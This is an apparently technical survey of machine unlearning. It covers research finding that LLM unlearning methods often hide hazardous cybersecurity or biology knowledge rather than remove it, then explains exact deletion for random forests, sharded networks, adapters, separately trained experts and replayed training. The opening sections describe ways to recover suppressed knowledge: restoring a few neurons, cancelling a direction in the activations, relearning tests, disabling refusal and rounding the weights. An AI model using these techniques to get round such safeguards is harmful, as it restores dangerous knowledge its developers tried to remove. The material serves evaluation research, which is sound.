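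Information that comes back after simple rounding of a model's weights is some of the best evidence that uncertified shifts hide information rather than remove it. Rounding uses no data about the forget set, so whatever comes back must have been in the model file all along. A developer can therefore undo a removal by accident when rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run.

### Looking inside the model

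Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, directly examined the activations of publicly available models from which other teams had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* concludes that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The detailed figures here come from a Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers tested 23 altered models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. In the usual format, where the model picks A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly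 before unlearning.

They found two main mechanisms. In some models, cybersecurity text triggers a change that scrambles the computation, much as RMU's loss is meant to do. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, including those altered with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. Neurons that were already active for all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active.

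A neuron here is one of about 460,000 small units in a model, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the activations when it is active. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their original state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. These neurons seem to control whether the model gives the answers rather than store the facts themselves, though they could in principle do the latter. In related experiments, deleting a single fact usually took between 44 and 273 neurons, so a few dozen are unlikely to contain many facts.

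For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers cancelled one overall direction in which unlearning had pushed the activations. The correct answer then ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. One direction can't hold the answers to hundreds of different questions, so this is strong evidence that the answers were still in the rest of the model.

The ranking test alone is weaker evidence. A model trained without the cybersecurity texts might also rank many correct answers first, because the same facts appear elsewhere or because wrong options often sound wrong. 凤凰网 reports no comparison with such a model.

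*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly concludes that the outputs change while the internal activations keep the knowledge. The researchers propose PARS, which trains the model against a probe, a small program that tries to read the forgotten information from the activations. A model trained this way could learn to fool only that particular probe, so they also tested PARS with membership inference, repeated sampling, relearning and adversarial questions, and it did better than the existing methods.

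An altered model may still know the answer and have only learned to refuse. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested this by disabling the refusal behaviour of a model altered with a variant of RMU. The model's score on hazardous biology did not recover, and the data ruled out an improvement of more than 1.4 percentage points. The experiment worked in only this model, because the others hardly refused anything at first, kept refusing, or were too damaged to test. The result rules out that refusal alone was hiding the knowledge in this model, but the knowledge could still be there, hidden by scrambled activations of the kind that RMU produces.

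### What relearning proves

A relearning test trains the altered model briefly and measures how much of the targeted information returns. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on a small amount of data, sometimes only loosely related to the forget set, could reverse the effects of unlearning in language models.

Tests that train the model further can be misleading, because if the extra data contain the forgotten facts, even a model that had lost them would learn them again. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests do add substantial new information, so a method could remove information and still fail them. They also found that results vary a lot from task to task.

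In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that largely avoids this problem. They split the unlearned facts into two groups so that neither could be inferred from the other, as with the birthdays of unrelated people. They then trained the altered model on only the first group and tested it on the second. 凤凰网 reports that the model recovered 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning. Since the extra training contained nothing about the second group, that information must have survived in the model.

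*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* also reports a check of the test itself, using facts hidden on purpose. The researchers trained facts into one set of layers and then suppressed them with gradient ascent on other layers. The test recovered the facts.

Without such a split, the way to interpret relearning is to run the same test on a retrained model. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) do this for image classifiers that are supposed to have forgotten one class. They adjust only the last layer, without any real images, and test whether the classifier can recognize the class again. Some recognition can return even in a network that never saw the class, because a classifier trained to recognize dogs and foxes has features useful for recognizing wolves. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained network's score from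 the altered network's. Several methods left the class easy to recover, but only some left it easier to recover than in the retrained network. Only that excess is good evidence that something from the forget set remains.

The excess shows only that the network still separates the forgotten class from the others better than it would have without the forget set, not that anyone could reconstruct the original images. This is a sign of incomplete removal for a company that has to delete a particular photograph, but it may be useless to an attacker who wants the photograph.

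When no knowledge returns, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short or the data poorly chosen. Some methods also make a model resistant to further training in general, so it could keep all its knowledge and still pass. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* warns that effective resistance of this kind would make the test much harder to use.

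A test may also find no recovery because the method never suppressed anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes one such method, called ATU. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy on hazardous biology was 69.8% both before and after ATU. Relearning after ATU raised accuracy by at most about half a percentage point in any of four models, which would look like thorough removal without the accuracy from before ATU.

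The same study shows that RMU, which did suppress answers in three models, had no such effect in the largest one:

| Model | Biology, before and after RMU | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.5% → 27.4% | 44.6% → 25.5% | 60.2% → 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% → 37.2% | 39.5% → 28.0% | 55.3% → 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% → 32.9% | 44.2% → 25.9% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
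| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% → 83.0% | 60.1% → 60.8% | 80.8% → 81.8% |

Different settings might have worked on Qwen3-32B, but a developer can't assume that a method with good published results on one model will have any effect on another. RMU suppressed the most on Zephyr-7B, one of the models its inventors tested it on, and that model also lost nine points of general knowledge.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) measures how fast information returns by testing accuracy on hazardous biology after 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps of training an adapter. It reports that a new method, LOCUS, slows recovery considerably. A recovery curve is more informative than a single score, but it would be evidence of removal only if it resembled the curve of a model that never learned the biology.

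### When hiding is enough

Some developers don't need to remove information. Ren and colleagues suggested that a filter for harmful knowledge may only have to control the model's output. That view is strongest when the company runs the model on its own computers and users can only send it questions. Those users can't round the model's parameters, read its activations or train it further, so most of the evidence above doesn't apply to this case.

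The results on adversarial questions and repeated sampling apply even when a company offers its model only as a service, because both methods require only the ability to ask the model questions. But Gupta and colleagues tested models without the protections a real service can add, such as filtering answers, limiting repeated attempts and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Several such barriers together may keep a hidden fact safe enough. The company would have to test the whole service to find out, because a high Forget Quality score for the model alone is very little evidence of how well the service protects the fact.

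This protection depends on conditions that are easy to break. Many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and those customers could use fine-tuning to make the model relearn the information. A company that switches to 4-bit parameters to save money may bring the knowledge back itself. If somebody steals or publishes the model file, anyone who has the file can run every test in this section. Hiding information offers little protection from the start when a model's parameters are openly published.

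Hiding is also a poor answer to a deletion request. If Dora asks the clinic to delete her record, she presumably objects to the clinic keeping it, and the clinic still keeps it if its model stores her twelve nights but doesn't output them. It is legally unsettled whether a suppressed record counts as kept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes fundamental mismatches between the technical methods and what policymakers hope to get from them, and a company creates such a mismatch when it reports a suppressed record as deleted. An outsider would also find it difficult to check whether the record had been deleted or suppressed.

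The retrained model may be the wrong standard for hazardous knowledge, since it could still infer a lot about toxins from ordinary chemistry. A safety team wants the model to be useless to a poisoner, which can mean performing worse than a retrained model would. A method that only makes the knowledge slow and expensive to recover is still valuable for that purpose, and evaluations should measure how much data, computing power and skill recovery takes.

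## Why is replacing parts of a decision tree exact?

A developer can remove a record from a decision tree without shifting the model, because the tree consists of separate choices. The developer can check which choices depended on the record and make those again without it. The rest of the tree is already what retraining without the record could have produced.

### How a tree chooses its questions

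A decision tree sorts records with yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. Training builds the tree from the top down. At each branching point, or node, the program tries many questions and keeps the one whose answers best separate the labels. A common measure of this is the Gini score:

score = sum over both sides of (share of records on that side) × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²)

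Here p is the share of positive records on that side. The score is 0 when each side contains only one label, so lower is better. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, built with some randomness so that they make different mistakes.

Suppose the clinic wants to predict which patients will stay longer than a week, and has records of five long stays and five short ones. Question 1 is whether the patient has at least two chronic conditions, and question 2 is whether the patient lives alone.

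| | Answered yes | Answered no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 long, 1 short | 1 long, 4 short | 0.320 |
| Question 2 | 3 long, 0 short | 2 long, 5 short | 0.286 |

The program chooses question 2. Then a short-stay patient who answered yes to question 1 and no to question 2 asks for deletion:

| | Answered yes | Answered no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 long, 0 short | 1 long, 4 short | 0.178 |
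| Question 2 | 3 long, 0 short | 2 long, 4 short | 0.296 |

Question 1 is now better, so a retrained tree would start with it. The clinic has to discard everything below this node and rebuild it from the nine remaining records.

Most deletions have a much smaller effect. If the deleted patient had answered no to both questions, the scores would be 0.344 and 0.296, and question 2 would remain the choice. Only two of the ten patients can change the choice if deleted, the two whose stays don't fit the pattern of question 1.

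### Deletion in a DaRE forest

In *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, Brophy and Lowd (2021) turned this check into a deletion method called DaRE ("data removal-enabled"). During training, each node stores how many records reached it and how many were positive. It also stores the same two counts for one side of every candidate question, and subtraction gives the counts for the other side. Each leaf keeps a list of its training records, which is itself a privacy risk.

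To delete a record, the program starts at the top of each tree, subtracts the record from the stored counts, and rescores the candidate questions. If the current question is still the best, the program follows the record down its branch and repeats these steps at the next node. It can skip the other branch, which never contained the record. If another question now scores higher, the program rebuilds that subtree from the remaining records in the leaves below. If no question changes on the way down, the program only has to update a leaf.

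The stored counts save computation. With ten attributes per node, ten candidate questions for each attribute and twenty levels, the program computes at most 2,000 scores per tree, whether the clinic has a thousand patients or a million. Without the counts, it would have to go through all the records just to rescore the question at the top.

For a numeric attribute such as age, each candidate is a threshold, such as whether the patient is 75 or younger. DaRE limits these to midpoints between two neighbouring values whose records include opposite labels, and samples up to k of them at random. Between 5 and 25 thresholds per attribute were enough for good accuracy. If a deletion makes a sampled threshold invalid, the program draws a replacement.

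### Random questions near the top

Rebuilding takes a lot of computation near the top of a tree, where a subtree contains most of the records. Brophy and Lowd therefore let the developer make the questions in the upper levels random. The program picks a random attribute and then a random threshold between the attribute's lowest and highest values. It ignores the labels when it picks, so a deletion can't make another question better. The program has to replace a random question only if a deletion leaves one side with no records.

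The removal is exact even when the program keeps an old random choice. Suppose the patients are between 20 and 90 years old, and the clinic deletes the only 90-year-old, leaving an 80-year-old as the oldest. The old threshold was drawn uniformly between 20 and 90. If it is below 80, the program keeps it, and every value between 20 and 80 is equally likely, just as in a fresh draw. Otherwise, the program draws again between 20 and 80. Either way, the threshold has the same distribution as in a retrained tree.

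Theorem 3.1 states that this is true of the whole forest, so the removal is exact and needs no noise.

The proof seems to have a gap, though, for the sampled thresholds on numeric attributes. It covers thresholds that a deletion makes invalid but not new ones that the deletion creates. Suppose three neighbouring patients are 60, 70 and 80 years old, and only the oldest had a short stay. The valid threshold is 75. If the 70-year-old is deleted, 75 is no longer halfway between two neighbours, and 70, the midpoint of 60 and 80, becomes valid.

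If the node had ten valid thresholds and sampled five, a retrained tree would consider the new threshold half the time. Under the published procedure, DaRE considers it with a probability of only 1/12, because it must have sampled 75 and then drawn the new threshold from six possible replacements. This difference probably has a tiny effect on a large forest's predictions, and in this example the program could avoid it by moving the threshold from 75 to 70 instead of drawing again. But as written, the proof covers only attributes with separate categories and nodes that consider every valid threshold.

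Like some of the certificates for shifts, the theorem doesn't cover deletion requests prompted by a model's decisions about the people making them. In *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) consider such requests realistic. If a randomly drawn question about postcodes leads some patients to ask for deletion, the set of remaining records depends on that question. DaRE would keep the question, while retraining would draw a new one.

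### Preparing the replacement in advance

HedgeCut, which Schelter and colleagues published in the same year, builds replacement subtrees during training, before anyone requests a deletion. It uses extremely randomized trees, which consider only a few randomly drawn thresholds at each node. HedgeCut tests whether a limited number of deletions could change the best question at a node. If they couldn't, it marks the question as robust and only updates the counts in the leaves when data is deleted. If they could, it also builds a subtree for the competing question and switches to it if that question later scores better. Brophy and Lowd note that HedgeCut therefore doesn't need to keep the training data.

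In the ten-patient example, a single deletion can change which question the tree uses, so HedgeCut would build subtrees for both questions. With 100 patients in the same proportions, it takes three deletions to change the question. If the clinic had trained HedgeCut to allow for two deletions, HedgeCut would mark question 2 as robust. If the clinic then deleted the records of three short-stay patients who answered yes to question 1 and no to question 2, a retrained tree would use question 1, but HedgeCut would still use question 2.

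Xu and colleagues list HedgeCut as exact, but it can be exact only up to the removal limit that the developer sets before training. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) say in *DYNFRS* that HedgeCut supports removing only 0.1% of the training data, which would be 32 people in their training set of 32,561 census records. (This is not the Wang who designed the pruning method.)

HedgeCut apparently lets developers remove more records than this limit. Wang and colleagues themselves timed it on removals of 1% of the data, and *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* (Zhang and Ting, 2025) used it to remove 1,000 of a dataset's 14,635 records. Because HedgeCut doesn't recheck its robust questions, a developer who exceeds the limit gets a working model, but no warning that it may no longer match a retrained one.

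Stored alternatives can also take a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues couldn't train HedgeCut on their two largest datasets, where it sometimes needed more than 256 gigabytes. They attributed this to a problem with its implementation.

They also measured deletion times of roughly 1 to 33 seconds per record, whereas HedgeCut's designers reported around 100 microseconds. These figures differ by a factor of at least about 10,000, so the two teams probably timed different things or ran the program very differently. Neither figure reliably predicts HedgeCut's speed in another system.

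### What DaRE gains and costs

Brophy and Lowd tested DaRE on 14 datasets of 14,635 to 11 million records. They counted how many records it could delete in the time it takes to retrain once. In a harder test, they drew 1,000 candidate records before each deletion and removed the one that required the most rebuilding.

| Version of DaRE | Average speedup | Range across datasets | Average with costly deletions |
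|---|---|---|---|
| No random levels | 257× | 6× to 12,232× | 52× |
| Random levels, 0.1% accuracy tolerance | 366× | 10× to 9,735× | 79× |
| Random levels, 1% accuracy tolerance | 1,272× | 145× to 35,856× | 263× |

"Machine Unlearning for Random Forests" reports that deleting a record from a DaRE forest is typically 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining, with a loss of less than 1% in predictive performance. On Higgs, a physics dataset with 11 million records, retraining took 1.3 hours. A DaRE forest with three random levels deleted a record in 0.28 seconds on average, and its error on new data was half a percentage point higher than without random levels.

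In the worst case, a deletion changes the question at the top of every tree, and the program has to rebuild the entire forest, which takes as much computation as retraining. Brophy and Lowd consider this very unlikely, because the trees consider different attributes at the top and deleting one record rarely closes the gap in score between the best two questions.

Large batches are a more realistic problem. The speedups are relative to retraining after every deletion. If a clinic can collect requests for a month and retrain once, a speedup of 257× means that retraining is faster for more than about 257 requests. In Wang and colleagues' tests on hospital records of diabetes patients, DaRE took 258 seconds to remove 1% of the data, about 814 records, but only 123 seconds to train from scratch. Brophy and Lowd describe a batch procedure that rebuilds each node at most once, but Wang and colleagues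 presumably didn't use it, since they write that DaRE can't delete in batches.

The accuracy results are mostly reassuring. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DaRE was within half a percentage point of an ordinary random forest on all nine datasets, while HedgeCut was 0.6 to 2.5 points behind on the seven it could handle. Zhang and Ting found a larger gap for DaRE, with an average score of 0.847 against 0.876 for a retrained ordinary forest. But their DaRE forest scored only 0.842 on a synthetic dataset where Wang and colleagues' scored 0.945, so the gap may come largely from how Zhang and Ting configured DaRE.

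DaRE's main drawback is its memory use. For Higgs, the forest took up 44 gigabytes, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary forest of the same size. Of those 44 gigabytes, 39 hold counts for the candidate questions and less than one holds the trees that make the predictions. Both kinds of forest also need the training data to process deletions. Including that data, DaRE used 6 to 26 times as much memory as an ordinary forest.

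### DynFrs

Wang and colleagues' own method, DynFrs, reduces the work in two further ways. It puts each record in only some of the trees. With 100 trees and a share of 10%, each record is in ten trees, and each tree contains about a tenth of the records. Rebuilding the ten trees that contain a record then takes about 1% of the work of rebuilding a full forest. This resembles sharded training, except that each record goes to several small models instead of one.

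It also postpones the rebuilding. When a deletion changes the best question at a node, the program discards the subtree and marks the node. Later deletions stop at the mark, since the rebuild will exclude the deleted data anyway. When a prediction passes through the node, the program rebuilds only the path that the prediction needs.

Wang and colleagues prove that deletion in DynFrs is exact, and their proof avoids the gap in DaRE's. DynFrs draws its candidate thresholds from the range of the attribute without using the labels, and redraws them all if a deletion changes the range. Each record is assigned to trees independently of the other records, so deleting one doesn't change which trees the others belong in. They also show that accuracy after deletion closely follows that of a retrained forest, but the proof is better evidence because forests with different distributions could have the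 same accuracy.

| Data | Training records | DaRE, one deletion | DynFrs, one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 11 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Diabetes patients | 81,412 | 293 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Synthetic | 800,000 | 2,265 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Higgs | 8,800,000 | 174 ms | 1.6 ms |

These times vary a lot between deletions, especially for DaRE on the synthetic data, where the standard deviation was larger than the average. In a separate test of sequential deletions with the postponement switched off, DynFrs was 22 to 523 times as fast as DaRE. DynFrs also used less memory on every dataset, although only about 4% less on Higgs.

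Postponing the work makes some users wait for it. Wang and colleagues simulated a service on Higgs by mixing a million predictions with half a million additions and half a million deletions. On a single processor thread, a deletion took 0.44 milliseconds on average and a prediction 3.7 milliseconds, but the slowest prediction took 1.9 seconds. That is acceptable for most purposes, but rebuilding during quiet periods might be better for a service that has to answer within a fixed time.

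The share of trees that use each record also affects accuracy. At 20%, DynFrs was about as accurate as an ordinary forest, and sometimes slightly better. Below 10%, accuracy fell sharply on the two datasets used to test this.

### Trees without exact removal

Not every tree model allows exact replacement with little computation. In a boosted model, each tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Suppose the clinic's first tree predicts 7 nights for Ana and Dora, the average for patients with their condition. Ana actually stayed 2 nights, so the second tree is trained to correct her prediction by −5. Without Dora, the average is 2, and Ana's prediction needs no correction. Deleting Dora therefore changes the correction the second tree should make for Ana, and the same can happen in every later tree.

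Methods for boosted trees therefore tend to accept some approximation or change the training. According to Wang and colleagues, OnlineBoosting can't fully eliminate the influence of deleted data. It took 74 seconds to delete one record from the Higgs dataset, though it was much better than DaRE at deleting thousands at once. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add and delete records in place. For a small fraction of the data, this is substantially faster than retraining, and some settings trade accuracy for speed. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) explains that another method, DeltaBoost, redesigns the training so that deletions disturb the trees less.

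Developers can also apply a shift to trees. In *FUTURE*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace each hard yes-or-no question with a gradual one, so that the forest has gradients. They then train the thresholds to make the forest unsure about the forget set while preserving its other predictions, and copy the new thresholds back into the original trees. The method works on any kind of tree ensemble, and they report that it is faster than DaRE when removing 10% or 40% of the data.

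The method isn't exact because it changes only the thresholds. The choice of attributes and the predictions in the leaves still come from training that included the forget set. Making the forest unsure about the forget set is also the wrong target, because a retrained forest normally isn't unsure about it.

A developer has to choose DaRE or HedgeCut before training, but Zhang and Ting's method works on an ordinary forest that is already in use. They train a few extra trees on the forget set with reversed labels and add their votes to the forest's. As with an adapter, anyone with the file can drop the extra trees and get the old model back. The extra votes can also overcorrect. After the removal of 1,000 records, the altered forests scored an average of 0.777 on those records, compared with 0.810 for retrained forests.

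### What makes trees different

The exact methods rely on a tree's questions being discrete choices. Deleting one record usually leaves the choice between two questions unchanged, so many nodes need no correction even though the record was used to choose their questions. In the clinic's first model, by contrast, nearly every deletion moves w at least slightly, and the new value has to be exactly right.

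The program can also verify this with little computation, because the labels affect the choice of a question only through counts. Subtracting one from a count removes a record's contribution completely, unlike amnesiac unlearning's subtraction of stored updates. When a question changes, the change affects only the subtree below it, because nodes elsewhere never use that subtree's results.

Wang and colleagues identify two properties that DynFrs needs: the developer knows which part of the model a deletion affects, and each prediction uses only a small part of the model. They say that neural networks don't fully have either property, although some research has looked for similar structure in them.

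## Can parts of a neural network be replaced?

A developer can replace part of a neural network exactly, but usually only if they planned for it before training. The new part and every part the developer keeps must come from a computation that didn't use the forget set. A network has no equivalent of a tree's stored counts, which show which parts a record left unchanged, so the developer has to control in advance which parameters each record can affect.

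### Why ordinary training breaks the condition

Suppose the clinic gives its model two layers, so the model predicts a × b × conditions. Both parameters start at 1, and the program trains on one record at a time, in steps of 0.01 times the gradient. Dora has one condition and stayed 12 nights, but the model predicts 1. The gradient is −22 for each parameter, so both rise to 1.22.

The network trains next on Ana's record, which lists one condition and two nights. Without Dora's record, Ana's would have raised a by 0.02. It raises a by only 0.012 because the prediction is already closer to 2. Dora's record has changed both layers and what the network learned from Ana's record. If the clinic later recomputes b without Dora's record but keeps a, Dora's influence remains in a.

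The same happens in every layer of a large network. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that each update reflects all the updates before it.

### Sharded training

One solution is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the records into shards and trains a separate network on each, without exchanging gradients between them. The developer then combines the networks' outputs by taking a vote or averaging their probabilities. The rule for combining them shouldn't be learned from the training data, or it might need unlearning too.

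If a developer splits a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains one network on each, removing a record means retraining only one network, on the 49,999 records left in its shard. The developer keeps the other 19 networks, so the removal takes a twentieth of the work of retraining everything.

Slicing reduces the work further. Suppose each shard has 50 slices of 1,000 records. The network trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and the program saves the parameters before adding each slice. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, training takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of work. To remove a record from slice 25, the program restores the parameters saved after slice 24 and repeats the later stages without that record, which takes 975 units, or 76% of the shard's training. Removing a record from the last slice takes 4%, and removing one from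 the first slice takes 100%.

The average is 67%, and more slices can't bring it below two thirds. In this example, removing one record takes about 3.4% of the work of full retraining. But the developer has to store 50 versions of each of the 20 networks. With a billion parameters per network, at two bytes each, that comes to 2 terabytes.

The savings disappear quickly when requests arrive together. If K requests hit S shards at random, the share of the data that needs retraining is about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards, that is 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues measured these results with 20 shards and 50 slices:

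| Data | Requests | Speedup over retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 points |
| House numbers | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five most likely. The loss is so large because each of the 20 networks trains on only about 64 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Averaging the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points on average.

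Another remedy is to start every network from one that already recognizes images. When networks for CIFAR-100 started from one pretrained on ImageNet, using ten shards reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the most likely label and under 1 point for the top five. However, the removal guarantee doesn't cover the ImageNet pictures.

A developer who can predict who will ask for deletion can also put those people's data in the same few shards, so that most requests affect only those shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the model's predictions less fair.

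SISA is exact relative to sharded training on the retain set, not to training a single network on all of it, so a developer accepts the lower accuracy of sharding from the start. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that this guarantee, like DaRE's, doesn't cover deletion requests made in response to earlier models. To cover them, its method selects each shard independently, so the same record can be in several shards.

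For large language models, Lizzo and Heck call methods like SISA rarely practical, because they need special training pipelines and much more storage.

### Sharded adapters

Adapters make the storage problem much smaller. LoRA, a common type, leaves a weight matrix W̄ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W̄ + XᵀY

If W̄ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and X and Y have 16 rows each, the adapter has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the number in W̄.

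*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) uses LoRA in a method called S3T. As in SISA, the developer divides the data into shards and slices. Within each shard, the developer first trains the adapters in the top layers on slice 1, then freezes them and trains the adapters in the next layers down on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone whose record is in slice 3 asks for its deletion, the developer switches off the adapters for slice 3 and all later slices. The adapters for slices 1 and 2 were not trained on the record, so they can stay, and nothing needs retraining at that point.

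A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every adapter in the shard. The developer therefore trains several sets of adapters with the slices in different orders, for example 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 set still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the 3-4-1-2 set still has working adapters for slices 3 and 4.

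Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured how many random deletions an image classifier with five shards of six slices each could handle before it needed complete retraining. With one order, the system fails once deletions have hit the first slice of all five shards. The expected number of deletions is about 30 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/5), or 68. With six orders, deletions have to hit all 30 slices, and the same formula gives about 120. The measured figures were 66.4 and 124.1. The adapters took up 0.21 gigabytes for one order and 1.26 for six, on top of 1.2 gigabytes for the fixed network.

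More orders also require more training beforehand. By the team's formula for training work, one order with six slices takes 58% as much work as ordinary fine-tuning, so six orders take 3.5 times as much. In a test with 1,000 deletion requests on CIFAR-10, S3T was then 2.8 times as fast as SISA and 25 times as fast as retraining after every request.

Accuracy stays close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned three Llama language models to follow instructions and tested them on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

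| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama2-13B | 50.5% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.2% | 59.2% | 59.6% |

These scores are from before any deletions. As deletions switch off more adapters, scores drop by less than 5% for images but considerably on some text classification tasks.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the method exact, but it is exact in a narrower sense than SISA. No active parameter depends on the deleted record. But when Dora's record is deleted from slice 1, the other records in the slice temporarily lose their influence too, whereas a retrained model would still use them. Anyone who can inspect the adapters will notice the missing ones and conclude that somebody in that slice asked for deletion, but they can't work out Dora's nights from the adapters that remain.

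### Experts trained separately

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. In these models, some layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, so deleting one expert leaves the influence of its training data in the others.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) train the experts separately. They start from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward layers to make a new expert, and trains it on its own data for 50 billion tokens. The original feedforward layers, which serve as the public expert, stay frozen, and so do the attention layers. The new expert runs alongside the public one during training, so it learns to work with it. The owner also trains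 the row of the router that determines when the model uses the new expert.

The developer then puts the experts side by side and stacks the router rows. No expert has affected another, so if an owner wants to withdraw its data, the developer only has to delete that owner's expert and router row, with no training. Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news from a model with eight experts. The model got worse at writing news, while its scores on other tasks hardly changed.

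They compared the result with a mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data. With four datasets, the average scores on 24 tasks were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

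Separate training therefore does not lower the score at equal computation, but lowers it by about 4 points when both models use all the data. Storage is the larger drawback. The eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters, so each extra expert adds roughly 4.3 billion.

The optional router tuning seems to weaken the guarantee. After combining the experts, the developer can train all the router rows together on public text that resembles the private datasets, so that every row adjusts to every expert. If the news owner leaves later, the remaining rows still reflect how the news expert behaved. For exact removal, the developer has to skip the tuning or redo it without that owner. Skipping it lowered the eight-expert model's average score slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

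Removing a dataset can also require changing the parameters that all the experts share. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines separately trained models by averaging the parameters outside the experts. Suppose three models have the values 2, 4 and 9 for one such parameter, so the shared value is 5. Deleting the third expert leaves the shared value at 5, although the average for the other two models is 3. To remove the third dataset completely, the developer has to recompute the average without the third model.

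Dropping an expert also works better for a publisher withdrawing its whole archive than for a person withdrawing one article. To remove a single document and keep the rest, the owner has to retrain its expert on up to 50 billion tokens. Splitting the owner's data into shards, as in SISA, could reduce the retraining, but would mean more experts or weaker ones.

### Replaying the training

A developer can also keep an early version of the whole network and repeat the later training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah, 2025) makes this exact to the last bit. During the original run, the program logs the order of the records, the random seeds, the learning rates and when it updates the parameters. It also saves the model and the optimizer's internal state from time to time. To remove some records, the program loads the last state saved before any of them appeared and repeats the remaining steps,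 replacing each removed record with a blank that has no weight.

Abdullah tested this on three language models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. In every case, all the parameters and the optimizer's state matched those of a separate run with the same blanks. The two runs share most of their code, so the match doesn't rule out a mistake common to both. The match also depends on using a single graphics processor with fixed software, because small rounding differences would break it.

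The standard here is a training run that leaves the removed records' places blank. Another reasonable way to train without those records is to close the gaps and regroup the remaining ones. In the smallest model, regrouping gave different parameters every time, even though it used the same data, so a developer has to say which method "exact" refers to.

Replay saves little work unless the removed records appeared late in training. If m records are at random places in a single pass over the data, the earliest is on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through. The program then has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. With five passes in random order, removing even one record means repeating 90% of the training on average, because the record first appears somewhere in the first pass. Removing a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-parameter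 model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

The log for that model takes up only 4.1 megabytes. A single saved state takes up 11.1 gigabytes, and the developer needs several to have any chance of skipping part of the training.

Replay loses no accuracy compared with the same training run without the records. But one of Abdullah's results is a reason for caution about the standard tests. After he removed 400 of TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, the model's Forget Quality was 0.00000004, while several leaky uncertified shifts score above 0.9. The exact model scored badly because the benchmark's reference model came from a different training run. The model scored almost as badly before removal, and it may never have learned much about the authors.

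### When the base has already seen the data

S3T, FlexOlmo and Abdullah's replays all start from a pretrained model, and their guarantees cover only what the developer trained afterwards. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly assume that deletion requests concern the private fine-tuning data and never the pretraining data.

Suppose the clinic uses the original model, with w = 3, as its fixed base and later trains an adapter on the same four patients. Removing the adapter returns the model to w = 3, not w = 2, so Dora's twelve nights are as easy to work out from the base as before.

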